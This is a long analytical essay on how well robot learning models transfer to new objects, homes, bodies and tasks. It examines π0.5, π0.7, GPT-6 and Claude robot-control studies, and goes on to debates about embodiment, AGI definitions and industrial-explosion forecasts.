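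Repetition also makes mistakes easier to fix. If a robot folds thousands of similar towels and often drops the same corner, engineers can collect more examples of that fault and train the policy to avoid it. In a home, the next failure may involve a different object in another room, and the company may have to learn about it from the customer.

A business can also have people handle the exceptions. One employee can help several warehouse robots, since each gets stuck only occasionally. Loki Robotics, whose wheeled robots clean campuses and offices, says it has run them in eight-hour shifts for more than six months, with remote operators taking over in many unusual situations. A household robot that often needs an operator may still be useful, but its owner has to pay for the operator's time and let a stranger look through the robot's cameras.

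## Do learned skills carry over to new objects, places and tasks?

Today's commercial robots work in settings where little changes from one attempt to the next. A household robot would face rooms, objects and requests that weren't in its training data. Researchers call success in such unfamiliar conditions "transfer", and some kinds are much harder than others. A robot that picks up a familiar mug from a new spot has shown transfer, but that doesn't mean it can work a coffee machine.

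### Six kinds of transfer

Suppose a robot has learned to put mugs on a shelf. The table lists six ways to make its job less familiar, roughly from easiest to hardest.

| What is new | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The mug is 20 cm further left, with its handle turned away | Trials from varied starting positions that the team fixed in advance |
| Object of a known type | A taller mug with a thick handle | Several mugs that the team kept out of training |
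| Room | A mug in a stranger's kitchen | Many homes, since a single one may resemble the training homes |
| Robot body | A larger robot with different arms | A robot that supplied no training data for the task, and ideally none at all |
| Combination of known skills | Putting the mug in a microwave, when the robot has handled both but never together | A search showing that the combination is missing from the training data |
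| Whole task | Gluing a broken mug | A search showing that the movements are missing too |

The order is only approximate, because a slightly different arm may cause less trouble than a dark, cluttered kitchen. A policy trained on little data can fail even on the changes in the first three rows. RoboDojo's best policy lost almost all of its score when the scene and the objects changed.

The evidence also gets harder to provide further down the table. Anyone can measure how far a mug has moved, but to show that a combination of skills is new, a company has to show that the combination doesn't appear anywhere in thousands of hours of recordings.

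If a company records demonstrations of the test task and trains on them, the task is no longer new. A good result then shows that the model learns quickly, as in Physical Intelligence's household challenges, but not how the robot would handle a new request.

### π0.5 in unfamiliar homes

Physical Intelligence announced π0.5 in April 2025 as a model that could clean up "an entirely new kitchen or bedroom." This claim belongs in the third row of the table because it involves familiar chores in unfamiliar rooms.

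Later work involving the same company shows how much the result depends on the chore. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned π0.5 on robot recordings of two chores in various homes, then tested it in homes not in those recordings. In a new kitchen, it put three spice bottles on a rack in 32% of attempts. In a new bedroom, it put a necklace in a jewelry box and a hair clip in an organizer in 25% of attempts.

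These figures probably understate π0.5's general ability, because the team picked the two chores after finding that π0.5 did badly at them in a new home. But a company can truthfully say that its robot works in new homes even if it can do only some chores there.

Physical Intelligence later compared π0.5 with two successors, π0.6 and π0.7, in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. The robots received 14 sequences of three to six instructions for tidying, opening furniture and wiping up spills. π0.7 followed far more instructions than π0.5. The score counts single instructions, so a robot that follows four out of every five gets 80% even if it never finishes a sequence. Figure's 56% counts complete tasks and comes from 30 homes instead of six rooms.

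### Learning from video of the target room

Kareer and colleagues mainly asked whether video of people could fill the gaps in the robot data. People wearing cameras on their heads and wrists repeated each task for three to five hours, and software reconstructed their hand movements. The team trained π0.5 on these movements as if they came from another robot, mixing them equally with robot recordings of the most similar task. The software couldn't determine how far a hand was open, so the model learned when to close its gripper from the robot data alone.

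| Test | What only the human video showed | Robot data alone | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spice rack | The test kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Dresser | The test bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | Sorting them by color | 57% | 78% |

The first two rows give success rates, and the other two give partial credit. The paper reports that human video nearly doubled performance, but only the spice and dresser scores doubled. The average of the four rose from about 42% to 66%, an increase of a little over half.

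Each experiment had only 20 to 40 runs. If the dresser figures come from 20 runs each, the difference is five successes against ten, which could easily be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the spice result.

The video for the spice and dresser tests came from the same rooms where the robot was later tested. The policy had therefore trained on video of those rooms, even though the robot data didn't include them. The study shows skills carrying over from people to a robot, but it doesn't show that a robot can cope in an unfamiliar kitchen. It does suggest a cheaper way to prepare a robot for a new kitchen. A customer might film a few hours of chores instead of hosting a robot and its operator.

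Kareer and colleagues also found that the robot needed the video to learn both how to choose the next step and how to carry it out. Its model first names the step and then works out the movements. When the team used video to train only the choice of steps, the robot misunderstood its own instructions. When told to pick up a spice bottle, for example, it reached for bottles that were already on the tray. When they used video to train only the movements, it chose the wrong steps.

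Video helped only after broad training on robots. Models with no robot pretraining, or with only a quarter of its full variety, gained nothing from the video. The benefit appeared when the pretraining was more varied, and was largest when it also included other types of robot. Without the video, the robot didn't learn to sort eggs and put them in the cartons at random, however varied its pretraining.

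### What Physical Intelligence changed in π0.7

Physical Intelligence claims more for π0.7, which it released in April 2026. Its announcement, *π0.7* (2026), describes "the first signs of compositional generalization," meaning that the model combines skills it learned separately. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) call the signs "strong" in the accompanying paper, *π0.7*.

π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters and builds on the design of π0.6. The larger change is in its training data, which includes clumsy and failed demonstrations, attempts by earlier policies, video of people and public robot collections. A policy that simply imitated all this would learn a blend of good and bad habits. The team therefore attached extra information to the recordings:

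- the next step in words, such as "open the fridge door"
- the speed of the attempt, its quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and whether the robot was making a mistake
- whether the movements controlled the joints directly or the position of the gripper
- for a quarter of the training examples, pictures of what the cameras should see shortly afterwards.

When the robot works, its prompt specifies a fast attempt with a quality of 5 and no mistakes. This extends the company's earlier Recap method, which labelled movements only as positive or negative. A separate image generator can also draw how the scene should look after the next step, updating the picture about every four seconds.

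Ai and colleagues tested the labels by training eight models to fold T-shirts, using four amounts of data, each with and without the labels. Adding poorer recordings could make the robot worse when the labels were left out, but it kept improving when they were included.

On tasks in its training data, a single π0.7 model roughly matched the separate policies that the company had fine-tuned for laundry, espresso and boxes. One model can therefore replace several specialized policies. But π0.7's training data included those policies' practice attempts, so the company had already done the slow work of improving performance on each task separately.

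### Folding a shirt with different arms

For its main test on another robot, the team had π0.7 fold T-shirts with a pair of UR5e arms, which are large industrial machines. All the company's T-shirt demonstrations came from other robots, mostly a smaller and lighter one. The model had trained on data from the UR5e arms doing other jobs, such as putting a pouch in a backpack, so only the combination of robot and task was new.

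With help from the generated pictures, the robot succeeded in 80% of trials and scored 85.6% on task progress. Each shirt started flat on the table. A trial counted as a success only if each of the three folds was within five inches of the intended line and the finished shirt received the highest neatness score.

When recording movements on the small robot, operators usually tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table. The larger arms instead came straight down, which suited their shape better.

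Ai and colleagues compared this with ten of the company's most experienced operators, who averaged 375 hours of practice steering robots. They knew the smaller robot but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e arms. Each made three attempts without a warm-up. Their success rate was 80.6%, and their task progress was 90.9%.

The success rates are close, but the comparison is imprecise. Twenty-four successes in 30 attempts would have a confidence interval of roughly 63% to 90%, and the paper doesn't state how many trials the robot had. The count must also differ slightly from the description, since 24 out of 30 is 80.0% and 25 is 83.3%, and neither matches the reported rate. The operators would presumably have improved by their tenth shirt, while the robot was not learning between trials. The test compares π0.7 with people's first attempts at folding shirts by operating an awkward machine, not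 with how well people normally fold shirts.

### Loading the air fryer

The air-fryer test involved a new combination of skills, or possibly a new task. The robot could earn one point each for opening an air fryer, picking up a sweet potato, putting it in and closing the fryer, and it didn't have to cook anything.

When the team only told π0.7 to load the sweet potato, it made a few false starts and finished only part of the job. It did much better when a person coached it through the steps, and better still with the generated pictures. The team then trained a second policy on the coach's instructions, and this policy directed the robot about as well as the coach had.

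Nobody had to steer the robot's arms to teach it, which could save a lot of work. But the final, fully autonomous version had already trained on coaching for the same task, so it is another example of quick learning, even though the extra data consisted of words.

Lucy Shi, a researcher on the project, said in an interview that an early air-fryer experiment had a 5% success rate, which rose to 95% after the team spent about half an hour refining how they explained the task (BusinessGhana, *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*).

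If that is right, the model could already make nearly all the necessary movements and was failing because of poor instructions. But Shi didn't say how many trials there were, and the paper doesn't include the figures. The percentages could come from one success in 20 attempts and then 19 in 20. The team was also adjusting the wording to suit the task it was testing, so 95% is the result for the best instructions it found. A stricter test would keep the wording unchanged and try it on a different air fryer.

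Coaching also means that a person supplies the plan. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the company, told the same interviewer that you can't ask π0.7 to make toast, but that it tends to work "pretty well" when someone explains which part to open and which button to push. The coached tests therefore measure whether π0.7 can make short movements with an unfamiliar appliance, not whether it can work out how to use it.

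### The air fryers in the training data

Physical Intelligence searched at length for where the model had learned about air fryers. It found two of its own recordings from a home, one labeled as pushing the basket into the fryer and the other as putting the basket on the left of the counter. It also found data in DROID, a public collection of recordings from a one-armed robot called a Franka. BusinessGhana reports only two relevant recordings in all, but the company lists more.

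The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the DROID video shows the arm opening an air-fryer drawer and putting a bottle inside. Together, the recordings therefore covered opening the fryer, putting something in and closing it. This is very nearly the tested task, except that the test used a sweet potato instead of a bottle.

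Physical Intelligence replies, in effect, that these recordings look very different from what its robot did. That is a fair reply, because a mobile robot can't just repeat the joint movements of a Franka arm. If the model did learn from that clip, it applied what it learned to a different robot, object and room. That would be impressive, especially if it needed only a few examples. But the model would have combined several easier kinds of transfer rather than invented a new task.

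Ai and colleagues write that with so much varied data it is hard to determine "which tasks are truly 'seen' or 'unseen'." A related skill may appear under a different label or as a small part of another job. In these tests, "unseen" means that the company did not deliberately collect robot data for the task, so the model may still have trained on something similar.

A more thorough search would help only up to a point. Searching the labels for "air fryer" would miss an example labeled "put away the toy" in which a robot pulls out a similar drawer. The model also started from an image-and-text model that had presumably learned about air fryers from the web. Shi said it was very hard to track down where the knowledge came from, "or where it will succeed or fail."

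The π0.7 team reports that the model's success rate is often above 90% on tasks in its training data, but 60–80% on unseen tasks or unseen combinations of task and robot.

### Combining skills or finding close matches?

In the optimistic interpretation, robots are beginning to combine skills they learned separately, as language models do. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a language model that knows French and can write JSON, a format for structured data. It can put a French translation into JSON without having practised the two together. A robot that could combine skills this freely would get much more out of its training. If it had learned 20 actions and 100 objects, it could in principle attempt 2,000 pairings, although many would make no sense.

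On a sceptical interpretation, the robot does well because a larger and more varied collection of recordings is more likely to include tasks similar to the test. It would still need new recordings for tasks unlike those in the collection. The Decoder compares this to a long-running dispute over whether language models score well because their training text contained the test questions or very similar ones.

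In one experiment, Ai and colleagues removed the most varied fifth of the robot data and retrained the model, which then did much worse on some short unseen tasks. Removing a random fifth did far less harm, so variety mattered more than quantity. This result seems relevant but can't show which interpretation is right, because both predict it. Varied data contain more skills to combine and also more close matches.

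The team's tests with reversed instructions are more informative, because a robot that relied on the closest match in its training data would repeat the old behaviour. In that data, robots put rubbish in the bin and dirty dishes in a tub, and the team asked π0.7 to do the opposite. The team also asked it to move food from a microwave to a fridge, having collected recordings only of the reverse. π0.7 followed the new instructions much better than earlier models, though it needed the generated pictures for the microwave task.

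I find this more convincing than the air fryer. The objects and movements were familiar, but the most similar recordings pointed to the wrong answer. This is good evidence that the system can rearrange known skills in simple ways, but not that it can handle an appliance whose parts move in a way it has never recorded.

Generalist AI has shown something similar with GEN-1.5, a model it released in August. *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*, an article on the Chinese business site 华尔街见闻, describes a robot that had learned to sweep toy blocks into a bowl with a brush. When researchers replaced the brush with a banana, the robot laid the banana sideways on the table and swept with it. When they gave it a dustpan, it pushed the blocks onto the pan with its other hand and tipped them into the bowl.

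The company had not taught the robot to use either object for this task. The dustpan is better evidence that skills carry over, because the robot changed its method instead of swapping one tool for another. But Generalist AI's previous model had trained on half a million hours of physical work, which very likely included someone using a dustpan.

GEN-1.5 can also attempt a task after one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, without retraining. According to 华尔街见闻, Generalist AI compares this to reminding the model of something it almost knows how to do.

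Ai and colleagues argue that the distinction has little practical importance, because remixing familiar behavior is the essence of this kind of generalization and the user doesn't have to collect new data either way. The owner of a robot that already loads the air fryer indeed has no reason to care how it learned. But the distinction matters more for a task nobody has tried. A buyer can expect success whenever the separate steps are familiar if robots combine skills freely, but would need to know what is in the company's data if they depend on close matches.

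For now, Physical Intelligence still expects customers to supply data. In October it opened a test version of a service that lets them upload recordings and fine-tune its models for their own work (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). The company says such models greatly reduce the data needed for a new task, place or robot, but it doesn't claim they remove the need for it. This is consistent with a model that succeeds 60–80% of the time on unfamiliar jobs, whichever interpretation is right.

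### A test that could separate them

A useful experiment would include tasks on which the two interpretations make different predictions. It could work like this:

1. The company finishes training and gives an independent group access to search the training data.
2. Outsiders choose the tasks. In some, every step appears in the data but the steps never appear together. In others, at least one step is missing altogether.
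3. The robot attempts each task a fixed number of times. The company adds no demonstrations or coaching and doesn't reword the instructions after seeing the results.
4. The outsiders find the most similar recording for each task and compare its similarity with the robot's success rate.

If the robot is combining skills, it should do well whenever it knows the separate steps, even if no complete recording resembles the task. If it relies on recordings that closely match the task, its success rate should fall as the closest match becomes less similar to the task. Tasks that include a step the robot hasn't learned would show the limits of either ability.

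Earlier tests have met some of these conditions. Holson chose his household challenges independently, but the company then trained on them. RoboDojo tested policies on instructions for new goals, and the policies nearly always failed. However, they had trained on little data, and RoboDojo did not test π0.7.

The team could also test the disputed example directly by removing every air-fryer recording, retraining the model and seeing whether it could still load the sweet potato. But retraining a model of this size would be expensive, and the team would first have to find all the relevant recordings. Testing a finished model on new tasks is much cheaper. Thirty tasks with ten attempts each would take 300 trials, fewer than Figure ran in its 30 homes.

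## Are dexterity and general AI ability linked?

Physical Intelligence trained π0.7 on robot data before giving it unfamiliar tasks, but OpenAI built GPT-6 Astra as a general model. Astra's attempts to control a robot hand therefore give some idea of whether dexterity comes with general ability. So far it has controlled robot fingers poorly. General models that write programs to control simple grippers have done much better, at least on tasks they could practise.

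### GPT-6 and the five-fingered hand

*HandsOn* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) presents 66 simulated tasks for five-fingered robot hands with 20 motorised joints each. Operators wearing sensor gloves recorded 18,000 demonstrations, about 56 hours in total, for the 50 tasks in the main test. The other 16 tasks have no demonstrations. Seven of these involve new objects or arrangements, six combine skills from the main test, and three involve soft objects such as a towel. People completed all 66 tasks in the simulator, so every task is possible.

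The team trained eight policies on the demonstrations and ran each 100 times on every task in the main test. Five were vision-language-action models and three were world action models. The best, a world action model called OpenWAM, succeeded in 29.1% of trials, and π0.5 succeeded in 24.9%. GPT-6, which received no demonstrations or training for the tasks, succeeded in 26 of 500 trials (5.2%).

The table groups the 50 tasks by the hand skill that decides success.

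| What the task requires | Eight trained policies, average | GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing or flicking without a grasp | 51.3% | 35.0% |
| Moving a hinge, drawer or lid | 42.9% | 6.7% |
| Picking up, carrying and releasing | 34.9% | 6.9% |
| Working a button, trigger or knob | 14.0% | 2.2% |
| Pouring or filling | 13.4% | 0% |
| Turning an object in or between the hands | 11.4% | 8.0% |
| Using a tool on another object | 2.9% | 0% |
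| Fitting parts together precisely | 2.2% | 0% |

The policies did best on tasks that a gripper or even a stick could do, and worst on those that need skilled fingers. The precise-fitting tasks had slightly more demonstrations than the picking and carrying tasks, so a shortage of demonstrations doesn't explain the difference.

Many of the failures came after the robot had reached the object. In one task, the robot had to slide a computer mouse onto its pad and then click. The fingers that hold an object often rest on its button, so closing the hand can press the button too soon. An early click ended 443 of 800 attempts. In another task, the robot had to hold two knobs at set angles. Each hand reached its target in about half of the 800 attempts, but both knobs were at their targets at the same time in only 38, and five attempts succeeded. The hands usually turned a knob past its target instead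 of holding it in place while the other hand finished.

On the 16 tasks without demonstrations, the trained policies succeeded in 0.0% to 0.9% of trials. The best score with partial credit was 12.9%, and no policy completed a task with a soft object. With new objects, the policies often failed at the pickup. When the task was to pass a block between its hands, the robot picked up the block in 40% to 88% of attempts, depending on the policy. It picked up a glue stick for the same task in only 5 of 400 attempts across all the policies. In tasks that joined two skills, the policies often did the steps in the wrong order. When the robot had to put fruit in a bucket and then take a photograph, it pressed the shutter too early in 311 of 399 attempts.

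GPT-6 succeeded in 3 of 160 trials on these tasks, or 1.9%. That is higher than any trained policy's rate, but the 95% interval runs from 0% to 3.8%. All three successes came from opening a bin and standing a bottle upright. Three successes are too few to conclude that a general model is better at unfamiliar manual tasks.

### The controls GPT-6 had

In these tests GPT-6 had to write out its movements as numbers. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) calls this direct robot control and contrasts it with vision-language-action models, which have a separate component for producing movements.

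GPT-6's only tool in HandsOn was a function called move_eef. For each movement, it had to specify the position and direction of the palm and the angles of the finger joints, up to 40 angles with two hands. Another program turned these numbers into a path for the arm, without checking for obstacles. GPT-6 received three camera views and the measured position of the hand, but it had no sense of touch, no measurement of where the objects were and no ready-made grasp. It kept images from only its two latest turns. People don't control their fingers by choosing 20 angles at a time, and a person who had to control a hand this way might do badly too.

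The simulation made one thing easier by pausing while GPT-6 was thinking. On a real robot, a slipping cup would have hit the floor.

GPT-6 also had a limited number of calls, normally 100 per trial, and an impossible command used up a call without moving the hand. Of the 660 trials, 260 ended because the calls ran out, 150 because simulated time ran out, and 221 because of an irreversible mistake or a broken rule. More calls alone would have raised the overall success rate to only 44%, even if every trial that ran out of calls had eventually succeeded.

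A better interface might have prevented some of the other failures, and Luo and colleagues don't claim to have separated GPT-6's ability from the limits of its controls. They quote notes in which GPT-6 seems to understand the task. When it had to open a laptop and then click a mouse, for example, it noted that neither object had moved yet and warned against clicking, but the attempt still failed. These notes are selected examples, but they are consistent with the kitchen robot example, in which GPT-6 directed a robot that had ready-made skills for grasping and opening drawers.

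*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, found a similar dependence on the interface. The researchers gave several general models direct control of a simulated arm with a gripper, and the models completed between 0% and 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. The researchers then added a cursor that a model could move over the camera image to find out what was at a point and how far away it was. On a set of ten tasks, this raised Claude Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. Giving Claude models more time to reason made no major difference, apparently because much of their trouble was in judging where things were.

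The models did far better when they supervised a vision-language-action (VLA) model, accepting or changing the movements it proposed. But on familiar tasks they did worse than the VLA model alone, because they sometimes overrode good movements. On three new tasks that the VLA model couldn't do, only Mythos Preview solved a significant share.

Some evidence links general and physical ability. Across all the robots and tasks in the main comparison, Anthropic's combined score rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Mythos Preview, although neither model had been trained to control robots. But the score includes legged robots and balancing problems, so it doesn't measure dexterity alone, and the steadiest gains came where another program handled the fine movements. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) also reports uneven results for GPT-6 across five sets of manipulation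 tasks. The model was competitive with trained policies on several sets, but had little success on RoboDojo and was far behind on RoboCasa GR1, which uses a humanoid robot.

### Writing a program for the robot

A general model can control a robot by writing a program in advance, rather than choosing each movement while the robot is working. The program finds the objects in the camera images, calculates where the gripper should go and moves the arm there. General models are already good at writing programs.

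*CaP-X* (Fu, Yu et al., 2026) tested 12 models on seven simulated gripper tasks, such as stacking cubes and inserting a peg. Programs that roboticists wrote for the same tasks, using the same basic commands, succeeded 88.5% of the time on average. No model matched that rate with a program it wrote in one attempt. The models also did worse as the researchers replaced ready-made commands with lower-level ones, such as a function that calculates joint angles. Earlier successes with robot code therefore depended partly on the engineers who designed the commands.

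The models improved when they could try again after seeing what had happened. The researchers built a system that describes changes in the scene in words, compares several candidate programs and reuses functions from earlier successes. It matched or beat the human-written programs on four of the seven tasks. The models did worse with camera images that lacked such a description than with error messages alone.

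Fu and colleagues also compared this system with π0.5 on 30 tasks from another simulator. When objects swapped places, π0.5 succeeded about 25% of the time and the code-writing system 20%. When they changed the instruction to name a different object, π0.5 almost never succeeded, while the code-writing system succeeded about 16% of the time. The code-writing system's general model was clearly better at following instructions, but neither system was reliable enough to use.

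A newer experiment on real robots has much better results. In *ACE-CaP-0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote programs for a two-armed robot with grippers. For each of eight tasks, it could test its program on the robot, and a person would reset the scene up to ten times. It could also build simulations and ask a person to demonstrate by moving the robot's arms by hand. The team then froze each program and ran it 30 times.

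The programs succeeded in 221 of 240 trials, or 92.1%. They plugged in a charger every time, taking about 100 seconds on average, and packed bread into a box in 25 of 30 trials. On RoboDojo, ten learned policies had failed all 100 of their combined attempts to plug in a charger. A program can therefore do a task that many learned policies fail, but the two tests used different equipment and preparation, so their results can't be used to rank the methods.

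In tests on the charger without simulation, the program succeeded 86.7% of the time when Claude could request human demonstrations on the robot, and 60% when it could request only written advice. Another program, which Claude refined in simulation first, failed all 30 real trials because it couldn't grasp the plug. The real depth camera had blind spots at close range that the simulated one lacked. The team developed only one program under each condition, so a second attempt might have changed the ranking.

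This is good evidence that general programming ability can produce reliable manipulation, but each program does one job. *ACE-CaP-0* also used grippers, which open or close with a single command, so the model could leave the fine detail of contact to the gripper. It could not do that in HandsOn. Nobody has yet reported a similar success rate for a general model writing programs that roll, twist and regrasp objects with five fingers.

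### Does intelligence need a body?

Physical skill could also make a system better at reasoning. Rodney Brooks, who now stresses the need for touch, argued more broadly in his 1990 essay *Elephants Don't Play Chess* that an intelligent system needs representations grounded in the physical world, which it gets by sensing and acting. AI researchers of the time had programs manipulate symbols, such as "block A is on block B", and assumed that cameras and motors could be added later. The title refers to Brooks's view that elephants have intelligence worth studying even though they don't play chess.

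Brooks's example of another approach was Herbert, an MIT robot that collected empty soda cans. Herbert had no central model of the office. Brooks summed up the approach by saying that the world is its own best model. One part of the program drove the robot until it faced a can. When another part detected that the wheels had stopped, it started moving the arm. The two parts did not exchange messages, because the second could get the information it needed from the state of the robot.

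Yann LeCun, by contrast, thinks an intelligent system needs an internal model of the world. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes a system that predicts the result of each possible action and chooses the actions with the best predicted results. Such a system could predict, without trying it, that pulling a tablecloth would bring down the glasses. LeCun thinks text alone doesn't contain enough information to build such a model.

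But his argument does not strictly require a body. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025), built along these lines, gained nearly all its experience from watching. It learned from more than a million hours of Internet video and then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings, and it could pick up and place objects in laboratories that were not in its training data.

The strongest evidence that AI doesn't need a body is that language models, which have none, now solve extremely difficult mathematics problems. Defenders of embodiment can answer that these models learned from text written by people with bodies, and so relied indirectly on physical experience. This is a reasonable point about where the knowledge came from, but anyone who makes it concedes that a system can acquire the knowledge second-hand, which the strong version of the embodiment claim denies. People who have never had the use of their hands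 also learn to reason, though they still see, hear and affect the world in other ways.

The evidence supports a weaker claim, that experience with a body is at least useful for learning to use one. Knowledge from text and pictures doesn't seem to give a system fine control of contact. GPT-6's results with robot fingers show this, and the image-and-text model without robot pretraining made only 9% task progress on Holson's household challenges. Whether experience with a body also improves the understanding of mathematics, people or even physics is a separate question.

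### What robot training does to other abilities

The evidence that robot training can damage a model's other abilities is stronger than the evidence that it can improve them. In *PaLM-E* (2023), Driess and colleagues at Google trained language models of several sizes on a mixture of pictures, text and robot data. The smallest lost about 87% of its original performance at generating language, while the largest lost about 4%. Robot data made up less than a tenth of the mixture, so it can't fully explain the losses. The result suggests that large models can learn about robots without forgetting much else.

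To guard against such losses, developers now take precautions such as freezing the image-and-text part of a robot model. These precautions also stop that part from learning from errors in movement, which might have improved its reasoning.

In HandsOn, Luo and colleagues showed several trained policies a scene with two balls and changed the instruction to name the other ball. Two of the vision-language-action models, HY-Embodied and LingBot-VLA, still headed for the original ball in 57% and 71% of cases. Another model, DM0.5, did so in 10%. All three had started from models trained on pictures and text, so they had probably learned to connect words with objects. Luo and colleagues suggest that the first two may have memorised which movement went with which scene. These two failed to use language to control the hand, but they may not have lost their language ability, since they might still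 name the balls correctly if asked.

To test whether robot training improves general ability, researchers could give two copies of the same model equal amounts of extra training, one on robot data and the other on ordinary video or text. They would then compare the two on mathematics, programming and questions about physical situations, since a better score at folding towels wouldn't show a general improvement. If Brooks or LeCun is right, the copy trained on robot data should do better at least on the physical questions.

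### Definitions with and without hands

People who disagree about whether dexterity is part of general AI may be using different definitions. The forecasting site Metaculus has two questions that illustrate this. Its question about "weakly general" AI requires one system to pass a conversation test, a set of language puzzles and a mathematics exam, and to learn an old video game, all of which a computer could do without a robot.

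Metaculus's question about the "first general AI system" also requires the system to be able to assemble a "circa-2021 Ferrari 312 T4 1:8 scale automobile model" or an equivalent, given written instructions and suitable hardware. In late July 2026, Metaculus listed forecasts of August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the first general system.

The second question also has a harder conversation test and requires high scores on tests of knowledge and programming, so the four years between these dates don't reflect only the time needed to solve robotics. The manual requirement is easier than it looks in one respect, because a single successful demonstration is enough. A robot that built the car once in 50 attempts could meet it and still be useless in a factory. The requirement still isn't trivial, since in February Rivière and Denain placed the assembly of IKEA furniture at the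 earliest of their five stages.

The Forecasting Research Institute uses a definition that doesn't require dexterity but is harder to meet in other ways. An AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expected this in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it happens before 2100. Both dates are well after Metaculus's date for a system that can assemble a model car. The institute asked different people, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that a definition that leaves out dexterity doesn't necessarily give an earlier date.

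Dan Hendrycks and colleagues offer a third approach in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define general AI as matching or exceeding "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and score models from 0% to 100%. Their tests follow the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed to classify human mental abilities.

That theory includes physical skill. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) gives a version with 16 broad abilities, including touch, awareness of one's own movement and control of movement. Hendrycks and colleagues test ten areas, which the paper describes as digital and non-physical. An AI could therefore score 100% on their test without being able to pick up a cup.

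Leaving out the physical abilities is reasonable for anyone who wants to measure thinking, but it is a choice. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that psychologists developed the theory independently of AI, whereas researchers later decided how to adapt and weight the tests for judging machines. It argues that researchers should disclose those decisions. A robot's failure to assemble a toy car would show that general AI hasn't arrived under the Metaculus definition, but would be irrelevant under the other two.

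### Which claims about AI need hands

It is often more useful to drop the word "general" and ask what a particular prediction requires.

| Prediction | Does it need robot hands? |
|---|---|
| AI automates software development | No, since the work and most of the testing take place on computers |
| AI automates AI research | Mostly no, as long as people build and repair the data centres |
| AI manages factories with human workers | No, because people do the manual work |
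| AI automates all labour | Yes, since this includes cooking, nursing and plumbing |
| An AI economy builds its own factories | Yes, or other machines that can do the same physical work |

Poor results in HandsOn are therefore weak evidence against the first two predictions. A system could write excellent software or design a better language model without being able to put a lid on a pitcher. The results matter a good deal for the last two predictions.

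*The industrial explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a paper for the research group Forethought, describes three stages in which AI might speed up physical production. In the first, AI directs human workers and makes them more productive. In the second, robots replace those workers and robot factories build more robot factories. In the third, nanotechnology allows tiny machines to build things from very small parts. Davidson and Hadshar expect this process to begin after AI has started to speed up its own development, and to be slower than that at first. They suggest that the amount of physical labour could eventually double in days or weeks.

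Binder (2026) gives a slower rate in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. Using standard data on American industry, he estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

Both forecasts depend on automating nearly all physical work, because the tasks that remain can limit total output. Suppose 5% of the labour needed to build and run factories still required human hands, and the number of workers stayed the same. Robots could then increase output at most twentyfold before the economy ran out of people to do that 5%. At Binder's rate, output would reach that limit in a little over four years. After that, growth could continue at that rate only if robots learned the remaining jobs or engineers redesigned the factories to avoid them.

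Redesigning workplaces could remove a lot of the need for dexterity. A factory built for robots can deliver parts the right way up and use connectors that are easy to grip. Skilled handling would be harder to avoid in repairs, where the parts of a broken machine may be in positions nobody planned for.

General ability could also lead to dexterity. If AI automates research before robots have good hands, as in these forecasts, it could then work on the hands. *ACE-CaP-0* is a small example, since a general model designed and improved the robot's programs itself. But Claude still needed a person to reset the scene between some trials, and a robot can only test a grasp as fast as its arm can move. AI researchers that work much faster than people would still have to wait for physical experiments, unless they had many robots or a far more accurate simulator.
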